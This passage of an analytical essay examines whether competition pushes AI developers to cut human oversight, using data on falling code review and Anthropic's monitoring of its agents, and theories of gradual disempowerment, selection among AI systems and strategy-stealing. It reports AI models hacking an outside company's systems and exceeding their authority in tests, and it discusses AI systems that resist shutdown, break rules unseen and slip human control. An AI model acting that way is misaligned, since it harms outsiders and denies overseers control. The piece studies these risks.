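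Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The study instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The study's main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use developers had reached by then. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to a best case,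 because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. The estimated gain in code from before 2022 was 12 per cent, which might have been due to chance.

Human review did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and people approved about half without commenting.

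These figures allow a rough estimate of what the company gained by relaxing its standards. Humans reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. At the old coverage of 89 per cent, the company could have handled only 2.4 times its original volume with that many reviews. It handled 3.1 times, so lower coverage let the company handle about 30 per cent more. If only reviews with a written comment count, the old standard would have allowed 1.7 times the original volume, and the company handled almost 1.9 times that amount. Both estimates of the gain are probably too high, because they assume that reviewers had no time to spare.

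The company's target counted merged changes whether or not anyone had read them. The usual signs of bad code did not get worse, either. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and after merging AI-written changes they were no more likely to open a bug fix than to start a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and the gradual deterioration of code that nobody understands. If cutting review causes such problems, they appear later than the gains, so an actor that judges by this year's results will keep cutting review.

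The evidence from other companies and projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. These people's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so they were already less inclined to wait for a reviewer.

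*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged open-source changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. However, many open-source projects have only one active maintainer and nobody else to review changes.

### Writing more and releasing little more

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, to study how much of the extra code turns into software that people can use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

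Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

The explanation in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.25. Suppose code became unlimited while human effort at the next stage stayed the same. That stage's output would then rise by at most a factor of

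(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it gets 1 per cent more code. If θ is one half, unlimited code raises output by 26 per cent. If θ is 0.9, output slightly more than doubles. This is more pessimistic than Amdahl's law because it does not let people who have stopped writing code spend the time on reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would shift their effort.

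The drop from 180 per cent to 30 overstates what an actor could gain by giving up oversight, because much of the human effort at the later stages goes into deciding what to build and making the pieces fit together, which a careless rival also has to do. In the model, unreviewed AI output is worthless until AI becomes good enough to need no review, so an actor gains nothing by skipping review before then. A safety-minded actor falls behind only if it keeps people in place after its rivals have found that they can do without them.

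More software does not always bring more customers, either. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces had more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may have been poor, or users may have been slow to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is the kind that would benefit AI developers most.

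### What Anthropic has measured in its own research

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

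Human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

By August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. These figures measure who does the work and do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. If the share reflects working time, and the AI-led part took no time at all while everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI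 also helped with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. According to a secondhand account on the website Globaia, METR's estimate for October 2026 was higher, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but even that is far less than the eightfold increase in code.

Human oversight at Anthropic has already become highly selective. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August, and software screened every action before it took effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. This human review takes very little time, so a rival would gain little speed by abolishing it. Its value depends on whether the automated monitors pick out what a person would want to see. Existing data don't show whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation*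 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track this.

Safety work also uses computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety. A rival with the same total that used none of it for safety would have about 6 per cent more for everything else. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, but a rival would want to do that work anyway because it also improves capability.

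The measurements suggest that a developer could at present work between a few per cent and 90 per cent faster by cutting oversight. The upper figure comes from a generous calculation based on one company's software output. In the table above, an advantage of 1.3 to 1.9 corresponds to AI that does its part of the work four to ten times as fast as people. At 50 times, the same rule about human review would slow a developer by a much larger factor. In AI research, a difference in speed may also compound, because each system helps to build the next.

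### Safety commitments under competition

AI developers are already somewhat like secure actors. They cannot legally sabotage or rob each other, but they compete for customers, staff, investors and chips. The comparison is imperfect because companies can go bankrupt and governments can coerce them.

Two leading developers have changed their safety policies to account for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge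 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's clause depends on what rivals do, and Anthropic's change depends on how close rivals are. If several developers are level with each other and all follow Anthropic's rule, none of them ever pauses. This is competitive pressure in the strict sense, since both companies changed their commitments before they had visibly lost any share through restraint. The changes are weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise would have reason to blame its rivals anyway. A company can also keep its safeguards after it stops promising to.

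Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it would change who is in front without giving the rest of the world time to deliberate. A slowdown could also leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic would slow down or pause if the others near the frontier verifiably did the same. But part of this reasoning depends on the danger that a careless rival's AI poses to everybody else. A secure actor would have less cause to worry about that, because a rival's machines could not destroy it. If it paused, it would still lose its lead and whatever influence came with it.

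Cutting oversight can also slow a developer down. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It later shelved a planned release because the model had exceeded its authority in internal tests. A developer that produces 30 per cent more per week by cutting review loses the whole gain if it has to stop for 12 weeks in a year. If the gain is 5 per cent, two and a half weeks are enough. A short pause in part of a developer's work would therefore cancel a small advantage but not a large one, unless customers or governments added penalties.

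OpenAI's models also damaged someone else's systems. In a world of secure actors, the intrusion would have failed, and OpenAI might have had no reason to stop. Strong defences protect outsiders from a careless developer's agents, which also reduces the consequences the developer faces for being careless. They don't protect against agents that go wrong inside the developer's own systems, where it has given them access.

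Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in 2026 concerned a different kind of restraint. The company refused to drop certain limits on how the military could use its models, and its revenue still grew rapidly. So a developer can hold to a value that loses it business and still grow fast. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown without the limits, and some customers may have preferred a supplier that had them. Refusing some uses also reduces a company's revenue without slowing its research, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company could have people check everything its agents do and stay competitive.

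### When production no longer needs people

Removing human reviewers is one step in a process that could end with production no longer needing people. AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes how this might happen. In his story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and managers soon find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that automate less fall behind because the others negotiate and make deals faster. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing come to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that can eventually produce everything it needs without buying from anyone else.

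At first people benefit from a flood of cheap goods. The companies appear to maximise production but actually pursue whatever their early training happened to reward. Their transactions are too fast and too strange for regulators to audit, and board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely placate it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

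The story holds only if AI can manage as well as work, the companies that delegate most win, and the automated sector can do without human suppliers. The companies' goals must also differ from what people want, and people must discover this too late to act. Critch argues that the story doesn't require a malicious actor. If one company refused to automate, another would take its place, with much the same result. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that doesn't depend on what any particular participant decides.

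Paul Christiano objected that the story mainly describes a failure to make AI systems do what their owners want. Systems that served the shareholders faithfully would warn them that the companies were poisoning the water, and few shareholders would want to carry on. Critch thinks making each system loyal to its owner is not enough, because nobody is responsible for what the companies do together. Loyal systems could still help owners agree on limits, unless some owners cared only about growth.

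Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need humans to keep them going. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats these people badly enough loses revenue and loyalty. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and consumer choices.

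*Gradual Disempowerment* then assumes that AI will be able to replace people in almost all of these roles, and that companies and governments will have strong reasons to let it, because those that refuse will fall behind. Institutions respond to whatever sustains them, so as they stop needing people, people lose influence over them, even if the institutions never become hostile. Today voters can rein in an economy that works against them, and public opinion can rein in a government. According to the paper, these corrections could fail together, because wealth from an automated economy can buy influence over both laws and culture. It concludes that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system ever seizing power.

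The comparison with oil-rich states partly supports the claim about dependence. Governments funded by oil revenue don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. This suggests that a country might protect itself by securing its citizens' rights before it automates.

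A common reply to both arguments is that people can live on what they own without working. Pensioners live on the output of companies they don't run, and a population whose AI systems did all the work could do the same if it owned the systems and the systems were loyal. This makes losing jobs less decisive than it first appears. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and that the state would also no longer need its people. The reply is therefore stronger for the first decades, when officials, judges and soldiers are still human, than for the long run.

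How far AI will replace people is also uncertain. People still supervise the work that Claude leads at Anthropic, and human effort still limits how much new software reaches users. But people can keep a formal role while doing less in it. At the software company, about half of pull requests still had a human approval with no comment attached. Board members who sign what they no longer understand would be in a similar position.

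Defence dominance weakens one premise of both arguments. A state that nobody can invade doesn't have to automate its government or army at its rivals' pace to survive. People who securely held their own land and water could also keep them out of a production web, although they couldn't secure the atmosphere in the same way. However, security against rivals does not protect people from their own institutions. If machines run the defences, whoever controls the machines is safe from the population too. A government that feared no invasion would also have one less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and loyal, because it would never need them to fight.

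## How competition can change which values hold power

A practice such as letting AI systems work unchecked can spread by replacement or by conversion. In replacement, or competitive selection, actors that already follow the practice outgrow the others. In conversion, actors that used to refuse the practice adopt it because they fear falling behind or because somebody has persuaded them. Both can happen even when every actor's defences are secure. A group that wants its values to keep their influence therefore has to watch its rivals' growth to guard against replacement, and its own members, successors and machines to guard against conversion.

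### The Price equation

In 1970 the theorist George Price introduced an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Nothing in it refers to genes, so it applies equally well to wealth. Let z be 1 for wealth whose owner is committed to restraint and 0 for all other wealth. The average of z, written z̄, is then the committed share of the total. Let w be the factor by which a holding grows in a year, and Δz the change in its owner's commitment during that year. The committed share changes by

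Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

E and the bar both denote an average weighted by each actor's wealth at the start of the year. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), measures replacement and is negative when committed wealth grows more slowly than the rest. The other term measures conversion.

Suppose again that a bloc of committed actors holds 90 per cent of the world's wealth and grows at 1 per cent a year, while everyone else grows at 3 per cent. The average growth factor is 0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 1.03 = 1.012. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.909 − 1.012 × 0.9 = −0.0018. Dividing by 1.012 barely changes it, so replacement reduces the bloc's share by about 0.2 percentage points in a year.

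Now suppose that the owners of 1 per cent of committed wealth also give up their commitment each year. The conversion term is 0.9 × 1.01 × (−0.01) / 1.012, or about −0.009. Conversion costs the bloc 0.9 points in the same year, five times as much as replacement. The balance changes as the bloc shrinks:

| Committed share | Points lost to replacement in a year | Points lost to conversion in a year |
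|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 50 per cent | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Replacement is slow while the rivals are small, so the greater threat to a large majority is that its own members change their minds. At these rates, replacement alone would reduce the bloc to half of the world's wealth in about 110 years, conversion alone in just under 60, and both together in about 37.

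Rivals can also adopt restraint. If the owners of 1 per cent of the rivals' wealth did so each year, the committed bloc's share of wealth would settle at about 30 per cent, even though committed wealth still grew more slowly. Without these converts, the share would fall towards zero. To stay at 90 per cent, the bloc would have to win over the owners of between 10 and 11 per cent of its rivals' wealth every year.

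Nobody has measured such rates for the values discussed here, but conversion clearly can happen without replacement. When the two islands abolished their day of rest, neither lost any share of wealth, but the share held by people who observed it fell from 100 per cent to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened safety commitments before either had visibly lost ground by keeping them.

The equation classifies change without explaining it, and how it divides a change between replacement and conversion depends on what counts as an actor. Suppose that careless companies in a committed country outgrow careful ones until they dominate its economy, and the government then drops its commitment. This is replacement if the actors are companies, but conversion if they are countries. A secure border doesn't prevent it, because the selection happens inside the country. Bostrom thinks a government could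 control selection among its own citizens and companies, for instance by taxing the practices it wants to limit. But the tax would slow the country's growth, and selection would continue among governments.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In 2004 Bostrom described two futures in which competition eliminates things people care about while technology continues to improve. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers," people learn to scan a brain and run it as software. These uploads can copy themselves, and in time they can replace parts of their minds with standard modules. An upload that rents an arithmetic module works more cheaply than one that does its own arithmetic. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that examines its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves can carry on, but they produce less and their share shrinks. Each replacement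 makes an upload more competitive, but the system left at the end may not be conscious.

This story requires modules that work well with many other modules. If a language module had to fit a particular arithmetic module, and both had to fit the same executive, the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this could be true but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds may be efficient only for creatures whose thinking has to run on neurons.

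In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but no longer do the things people now do for their own sake, such as joking, playing games and spending time with friends. The most productive life might consist of uninterrupted, repetitive work. Minds that could bear such a life would then outcompete minds that wanted time off.

Few people today try to have as many descendants as possible. Very few men, for example, donate to every sperm bank that would accept them. But Bostrom argues that present desires are poor evidence of which desires will last. Human desires evolved under older conditions and haven't adjusted to modern ones. Given enough time in stable conditions, selection would probably favour people who wanted large families for their own sake, or cultures that taught people to want them.

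The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, show how quickly a culture can grow without attacking anyone. Bostrom cites a 1953 study that found an average of nine children per woman. If all the children survived, stayed and had as many children themselves, the community would grow about 4.5-fold each generation. It would stop growing only if nearly four-fifths of the children left, so a culture with a birth rate this high can lose most of its children to other ways of life and still grow.

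Play might survive if it served as a signal. A peacock's heavy tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and human dancing, wit and poetry may advertise similar qualities. Bostrom doubts that signaling would protect play for long. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might make such displays unnecessary.

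Replacement and conversion both occur in these scenarios. An upload converts when it rents out one more of its faculties, and it loses share if it refuses. Competitive pressure could also cause such changes long before selection did. Bostrom doesn't claim that either future is likely. He says we have no strong reason to assume either that competition leads there by default or that it doesn't.

### Natural selection among AI systems

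Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks selection of this kind has already begun to shape AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on three conditions for selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems differ because many developers build them for many purposes. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some spread faster because more people adopt or imitate them. Selection doesn't need exact copying or anything like birth, and many generations of software can pass in the time a human takes to grow up.

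Hendrycks adds that selection tends to favour selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends to be selfish. Suppose one company instructs its AI agents never to break the law and another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can occasionally profit from breaking the law, so they tend to earn more and other companies copy them. Likewise, a system that a company depends on for its daily operations is hard to switch off, so it will probably outlast one that is easy to switch off. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but by this argument other developers' selfish systems will outcompete them.

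The definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. Hendrycks also counts many cases of a machine doing a job that a person used to do. With a definition this broad, showing that selfish systems will spread doesn't yet show that dangerous ones will.

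Lewontin's conditions also do not determine which traits spread. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow, unreliable and insecure, and Chrome gained them by working better. That selection mostly served the users. Whether selection among AI systems favours careful or careless ones depends on the sign of the covariance in Price's equation, which customers, courts and insurers all influence. Hendrycks replies that buyers can reward a system for seeming useful as well as for being useful, and may be unable to tell the difference once the system knows more than they do.

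His historical evidence is that AI has become less transparent as it has improved. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. This supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that selfish behaviour will spread, since AlphaZero only played games.

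Hendrycks is certain that selection will operate and treats only its strength as an open question. Selection will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many varieties of them, and if economic or military competition is intense. Secure defences would reduce the military pressure but not the economic pressure.

### Copying exactly and designing deliberately

Selection needs differences to act on, so if everyone is equally committed to restraint, the covariance is zero and replacement cannot occur. Animals can't avoid producing varied offspring, but software can copy itself exactly. Bostrom expects advanced societies to make copying errors negligible by checking each copy before running it. They could also encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering its behaviour. People choose which AI systems to build, and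 a large population of them need not be varied. For example, the roughly 30,000 agents at work at Anthropic in August 2026 were presumably copies of a few models.

But identical copies can become different after they start running. Bostrom points out that they learn, gain new abilities and encounter new ideas, and that combining familiar mental modules can have unexpected results. A society could prevent this only by forbidding experiment and growth, which he considers undesirable in itself. Hendrycks adds that users want systems adapted to their own purposes. Developers may also want variety, because anyone who finds a weakness in one agent has found it in every identical copy.

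Competition between actors is the larger difficulty. A company can give all its own agents the same cautious design, but it can't make its rivals use that design, and nobody can force a secure actor to adopt it. Hendrycks similarly argues that breeding AI for good behaviour would work much better with a single developer free from competition than with many developers.

Even so, making careless actors rare delays their rise a great deal. If their wealth grows at 3 per cent a year and committed actors' wealth grows at 1 per cent, careless actors who start with a billionth of the world's wealth would need a little over 1,000 years to catch up, compared with 110 years if they start with a tenth. If physical limits stopped them after their wealth had grown a billionfold, they would hold only about 0.1 per cent of the total at that point, because committed actors' wealth would have grown about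 a thousandfold in the meantime. This assumes that no new careless actors arise, by conversion or otherwise. If the owners of just 0.01 per cent of committed wealth converted each year, the first year's converts alone would hold about 100,000 times the original billionth.

Exact copying could help with conversion too, because a copied mind starts with the commitments of the original. Bostrom suggests that people might also make safety pacts. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse the change if the original would have disliked who it became.

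### The strategy-stealing assumption

Committed actors would not need to fear being replaced if they could grow as fast as anyone else. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) explores the claim that they can. He took the name from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move, then follow that same strategy and win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy.

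In Christiano's version, the rival is an AI that doesn't share human goals. Whatever plan the AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with the same resources can follow a similar one and gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

The argument for the claim is based on symmetry. Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and the AI controls 1 per cent. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred should expect to end up with the same amount, so humans should expect to keep 99 per cent. Values and growth then do not vary together, so the replacement term in Price's equation is zero. Good values keep their original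 share even if they are no better at competing.

One reader objected with the story of a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent and learns, just as the bullet hits him, that the winning strategy is to shoot first. Christiano means instead that the human group's AI would use the same planning methods as the rival's AI, and so find equally good plans without having to watch the rival. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the assumption with him at length, doubted that an AI could plan this well while its human users still set its goals.

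Defence dominance makes the assumption more plausible, because some of the eleven ways Christiano thought it might fail depend on threats. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make the same threat back because the AI would not fall ill. A group with 1 per cent of the world's resources could demand half by threatening to destroy everything. Neither threat would work against secure actors.

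But copying a rival can mean giving up some of one's own values. Someone who values a weekly day of rest would have to give it up to copy a rival that works seven days a week, while someone who wants to fill the world with happiness gives up nothing by gathering resources as a rival does. Under the assumption, values about how to eventually use wealth are therefore much safer than values about how to live while acquiring it. A commitment to oversight is the second kind of value if the actor thinks a lapse could be impossible to undo.

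Christiano treated the assumption as a plausible default and looked for exceptions. He thought the most important exception was a failure to make AI systems do what people want, because humans would then be unable to use the best tools for gaining influence. A later reader of the post thought his exceptions made a better case against the assumption than for it.

### Advantages that others might be unable to copy

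Moral constraints handicap the actors who hold them. Refusing to lie or steal is less of a handicap among secure actors, because theft fails and successful defences also stop fraud. Other constraints, such as refusing to make people work through the night, still slow an actor's growth within its own borders.

The most productive method may sometimes be one that a good actor wants to prevent. Wei Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running vast numbers of programs that suffer. A rival might choose such methods deliberately, knowing that a compassionate actor would not copy them, though Christiano was not sure this was possible. Carlsmith similarly worries that some form of tyranny might compete better than liberal societies. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but that is a short trial involving few of the possible systems. A liberal society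 secure from conquest would still have to choose between losing share and becoming more like the tyranny.

The fragility of human bodies matters less when threats don't work. People still need food, air and room to live, which a society of machines could do without. Suppose two equally large economies reinvest everything they produce, except that one spends a fixed amount, 5 per cent of its initial output, on keeping its people alive. It falls behind at first, but the cost shrinks relative to its growing output, and in the long run it stays about 95 per cent as large as its rival. Human needs would permanently reduce its growth rate only if the population or its standard of living grew as fast as the economy. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so Christiano thought fragility could be a disadvantage for either side.

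Carlsmith observes that actors who don't mind if their successors want something different save whatever others spend on preventing such changes. For a large majority, though, the spending could be well worth it. When committed actors hold 90 per cent of the world's wealth, reducing the conversion rate from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent preserves as much share over the next year as one extra percentage point of growth would add. A small minority benefits much less from the same reduction. With 10 per cent of the wealth, it would have to reduce conversion by 0.9 percentage points to make up for losing one percentage point of growth.

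Christiano worries little about ordinary change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century nobleman with precise wishes for the future could do little to secure them, but one who trusted his descendants' judgement needed only to avoid ruining their chances. Christiano feels some obligation to give later generations the same freedom that earlier ones gave him. He worries more about stranger changes, such as those that genetic engineering might cause. On his view, some conversion isn't a loss, and the equation treats a change that people would endorse after careful thought the same as one they would regret.

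The possibility that some values are easier to spread by argument than others is harder to dismiss, because defences against force don't stop open argument. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with emphasising the problem, imagines that people are easier to convince of a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of subtle values full of exceptions. Supporters of the simple creed could then grow in number by persuasion in a way that supporters of subtle values could not. A machine might also search through every possible argument for one that worked on a particular person. If an AI takes its goals from whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI and all its resources by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to outsiders only under tight control, but many would be unwilling to live that way. A community that accepted the isolation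 would lose fewer people to other values, but it would probably also win fewer converts.

Careful thought takes time. Carlsmith notes that an actor may gain an advantage by never asking whether its methods are wrong, even if the answer would horrify it. As machines get faster, time spent on such reflection becomes a greater disadvantage, as does time spent on human review of AI systems' work.

Wei Dai objects that a person whose AI follows their instructions is like someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is gaining better positions, but can only respond by handing the whole game to another program whose only goal is to win. Christiano answers that an owner could ask their AI for flexible influence in general and insist on staying in control. The AI could then plan as well as its rivals without the owner having to understand every move. This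 depends on owners being able to tell whether they are still in control when they no longer understand the plan.

People may also fail to think ahead. Christiano applies the assumption only to people's preferences about the distant future, and accepts that an AI that cares more about that future could gain a one-time advantage. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of the world's wealth but spend nine-tenths of it on themselves, while an AI invests its whole 1 per cent. The humans invest 9.9 units for every unit the AI invests, so they start with about 91 per cent of the investment instead of 99. Wei Dai thought such a loss might still be very large, because on reflection people might wish they had cared far more about the future. If people repeated the choice with each year's income, the loss would recur, as it did for the impatient trader who sold her harvests.

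### Which rivals would actually appear

Each of these handicaps matters only if some rival lacks it. A competing state may have its own holy days, frail citizens and fear of losing its traditions, and handicaps that both sides bear equally don't change their relative shares. As Carlsmith concedes, real rivals may come from a much narrower range than critics of the assumption imagine. But in the long run the fastest-growing rival matters more than the average one, so a few actors without these handicaps could outweigh many who have them. The argument for not worrying therefore depends on such actors staying very rare, or on growth reaching its limits before they catch up.

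Bad values can be handicaps too. Hendrycks rejects the familiar story of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, partly because an obsession with paperclips would put it at a disadvantage against rivals without one. The same reasoning applies to cruelty, revenge and the pursuit of glory, all of which consume resources. It doesn't apply to maximising power, because an actor with only that goal by definition spends nothing on other ends.

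There may also be no single ranking of competitors. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land, and that A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Several kinds of values could then persist, each held in check by another. This is less likely among secure actors, because they can't fight. If each actor's growth rate doesn't depend on who its rivals are, the fastest-growing actor gains share from all the others. A cycle would need some other interaction, such as trade or persuasion, in which the fastest-growing actor had a particular weakness.

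Trade rewards those who serve other people, so competition might favour good values. Carlsmith replies that markets serve whoever can pay. If selection moves wealth to actors with other values, companies will supply what those actors want instead.

Honesty might be a more lasting advantage, especially among secure actors. Nobody can force a secure state to repay a loan, so lenders have to rely on its reputation or its character. A state that would keep its word even when it would gain by cheating could borrow more, and on better terms, than a state known to keep its word only when it benefits. But a calculating state could also copy an honest one, repaying every small loan for decades to acquire the same reputation. The honest state keeps its advantage only if lenders can tell it apart from one that will default once a loan is large enough.

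## Arms production and technology races behind secure defences

An actor that keeps growing more slowly than its rivals may eventually lose its security, even if defence is cheap. Suppose an attacker has to spend k dollars to overcome each dollar a defender spends. The defender holds out as long as it spends at least 1/k as much as the attacker. If k is 100 and both spend the same fraction of their output on arms, the defender is safe until the attacker's economy is 100 times the size of its own.

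If the two growth rates differ by d, and the defender at first spends D₀ on arms and the attacker A₀, the defender's security lasts for

T = ln(k × D₀/A₀) / d

years. When both start out equal and their growth rates differ by 2 percentage points, T is ln 100 / 0.02, or about 230 years. If the defender grows at 1 per cent and the attacker at 3, the defender is by then ten times as rich as it was at the start. It loses its security anyway, because the attacker is a thousand times as rich. Other assumptions give very different results:

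| Case (k starts at 100) | Years of security, roughly |
|---|---|
| Equal start, growth differs by 2 points | 230 |
| Same, but the defender starts nine times as large | 340 |
| Same as the first case, but the attacker spends ten times the defender's share of output on arms | 115 |
| Same as the first case, but k falls by 1 per cent a year | 150 |
| Attacker's economy doubles every year, restraint costs the defender a tenth of its growth rate | 66 |
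| Attacker's economy doubles every month, restraint costs the same | 5.5 |

If restraint reduces the defender's growth rate by only a tenth, the two fast-growing economies would probably reach physical limits before the attacker's became 100 times as large as the defender's. The attacker's economy would have to grow by a factor of 100 billion billion to open a gap that wide. If growth stopped once the attacker's economy had grown a billionfold, it would be only about eight times as large as the defender's. For the gap to reach a hundredfold by then, restraint would have to reduce the defender's growth rate by more than about 22 per cent. Copying can also keep the gap from getting that wide.

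A new weapon can end security much sooner. If one is invented at the start of the first case and reduces k from 100 to 10, the defender has 115 years left instead of 230. If it is invented after year 115, the attacker is already more than ten times as large, and the defender is safe only until the attacker has built it. So a defender can fall behind for a century without visible harm and then lose its security within a few years. But if better defences raise k by 2 per cent a year, they offset a 2-point difference in growth, and security lasts indefinitely.

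A defender that has reached its limit can still spend a larger share of its output on arms. In the first case, raising that share from 2 to 20 per cent would give the defender another 115 years, if the higher spending didn't slow its growth. It probably would slow growth, since money spent on arms can't also be spent on factories.

### Why the superpowers kept building

The nuclear rivalry between the superpowers is the closest thing to a historical test of competition behind secure defences. The superpowers were never strictly secure, because nuclear weapons protect a country by threatening retaliation, and each side could destroy the other's cities. But neither could conquer the other, and Jervis wrote in 1978 that this was equivalent to an advantage for the defence.

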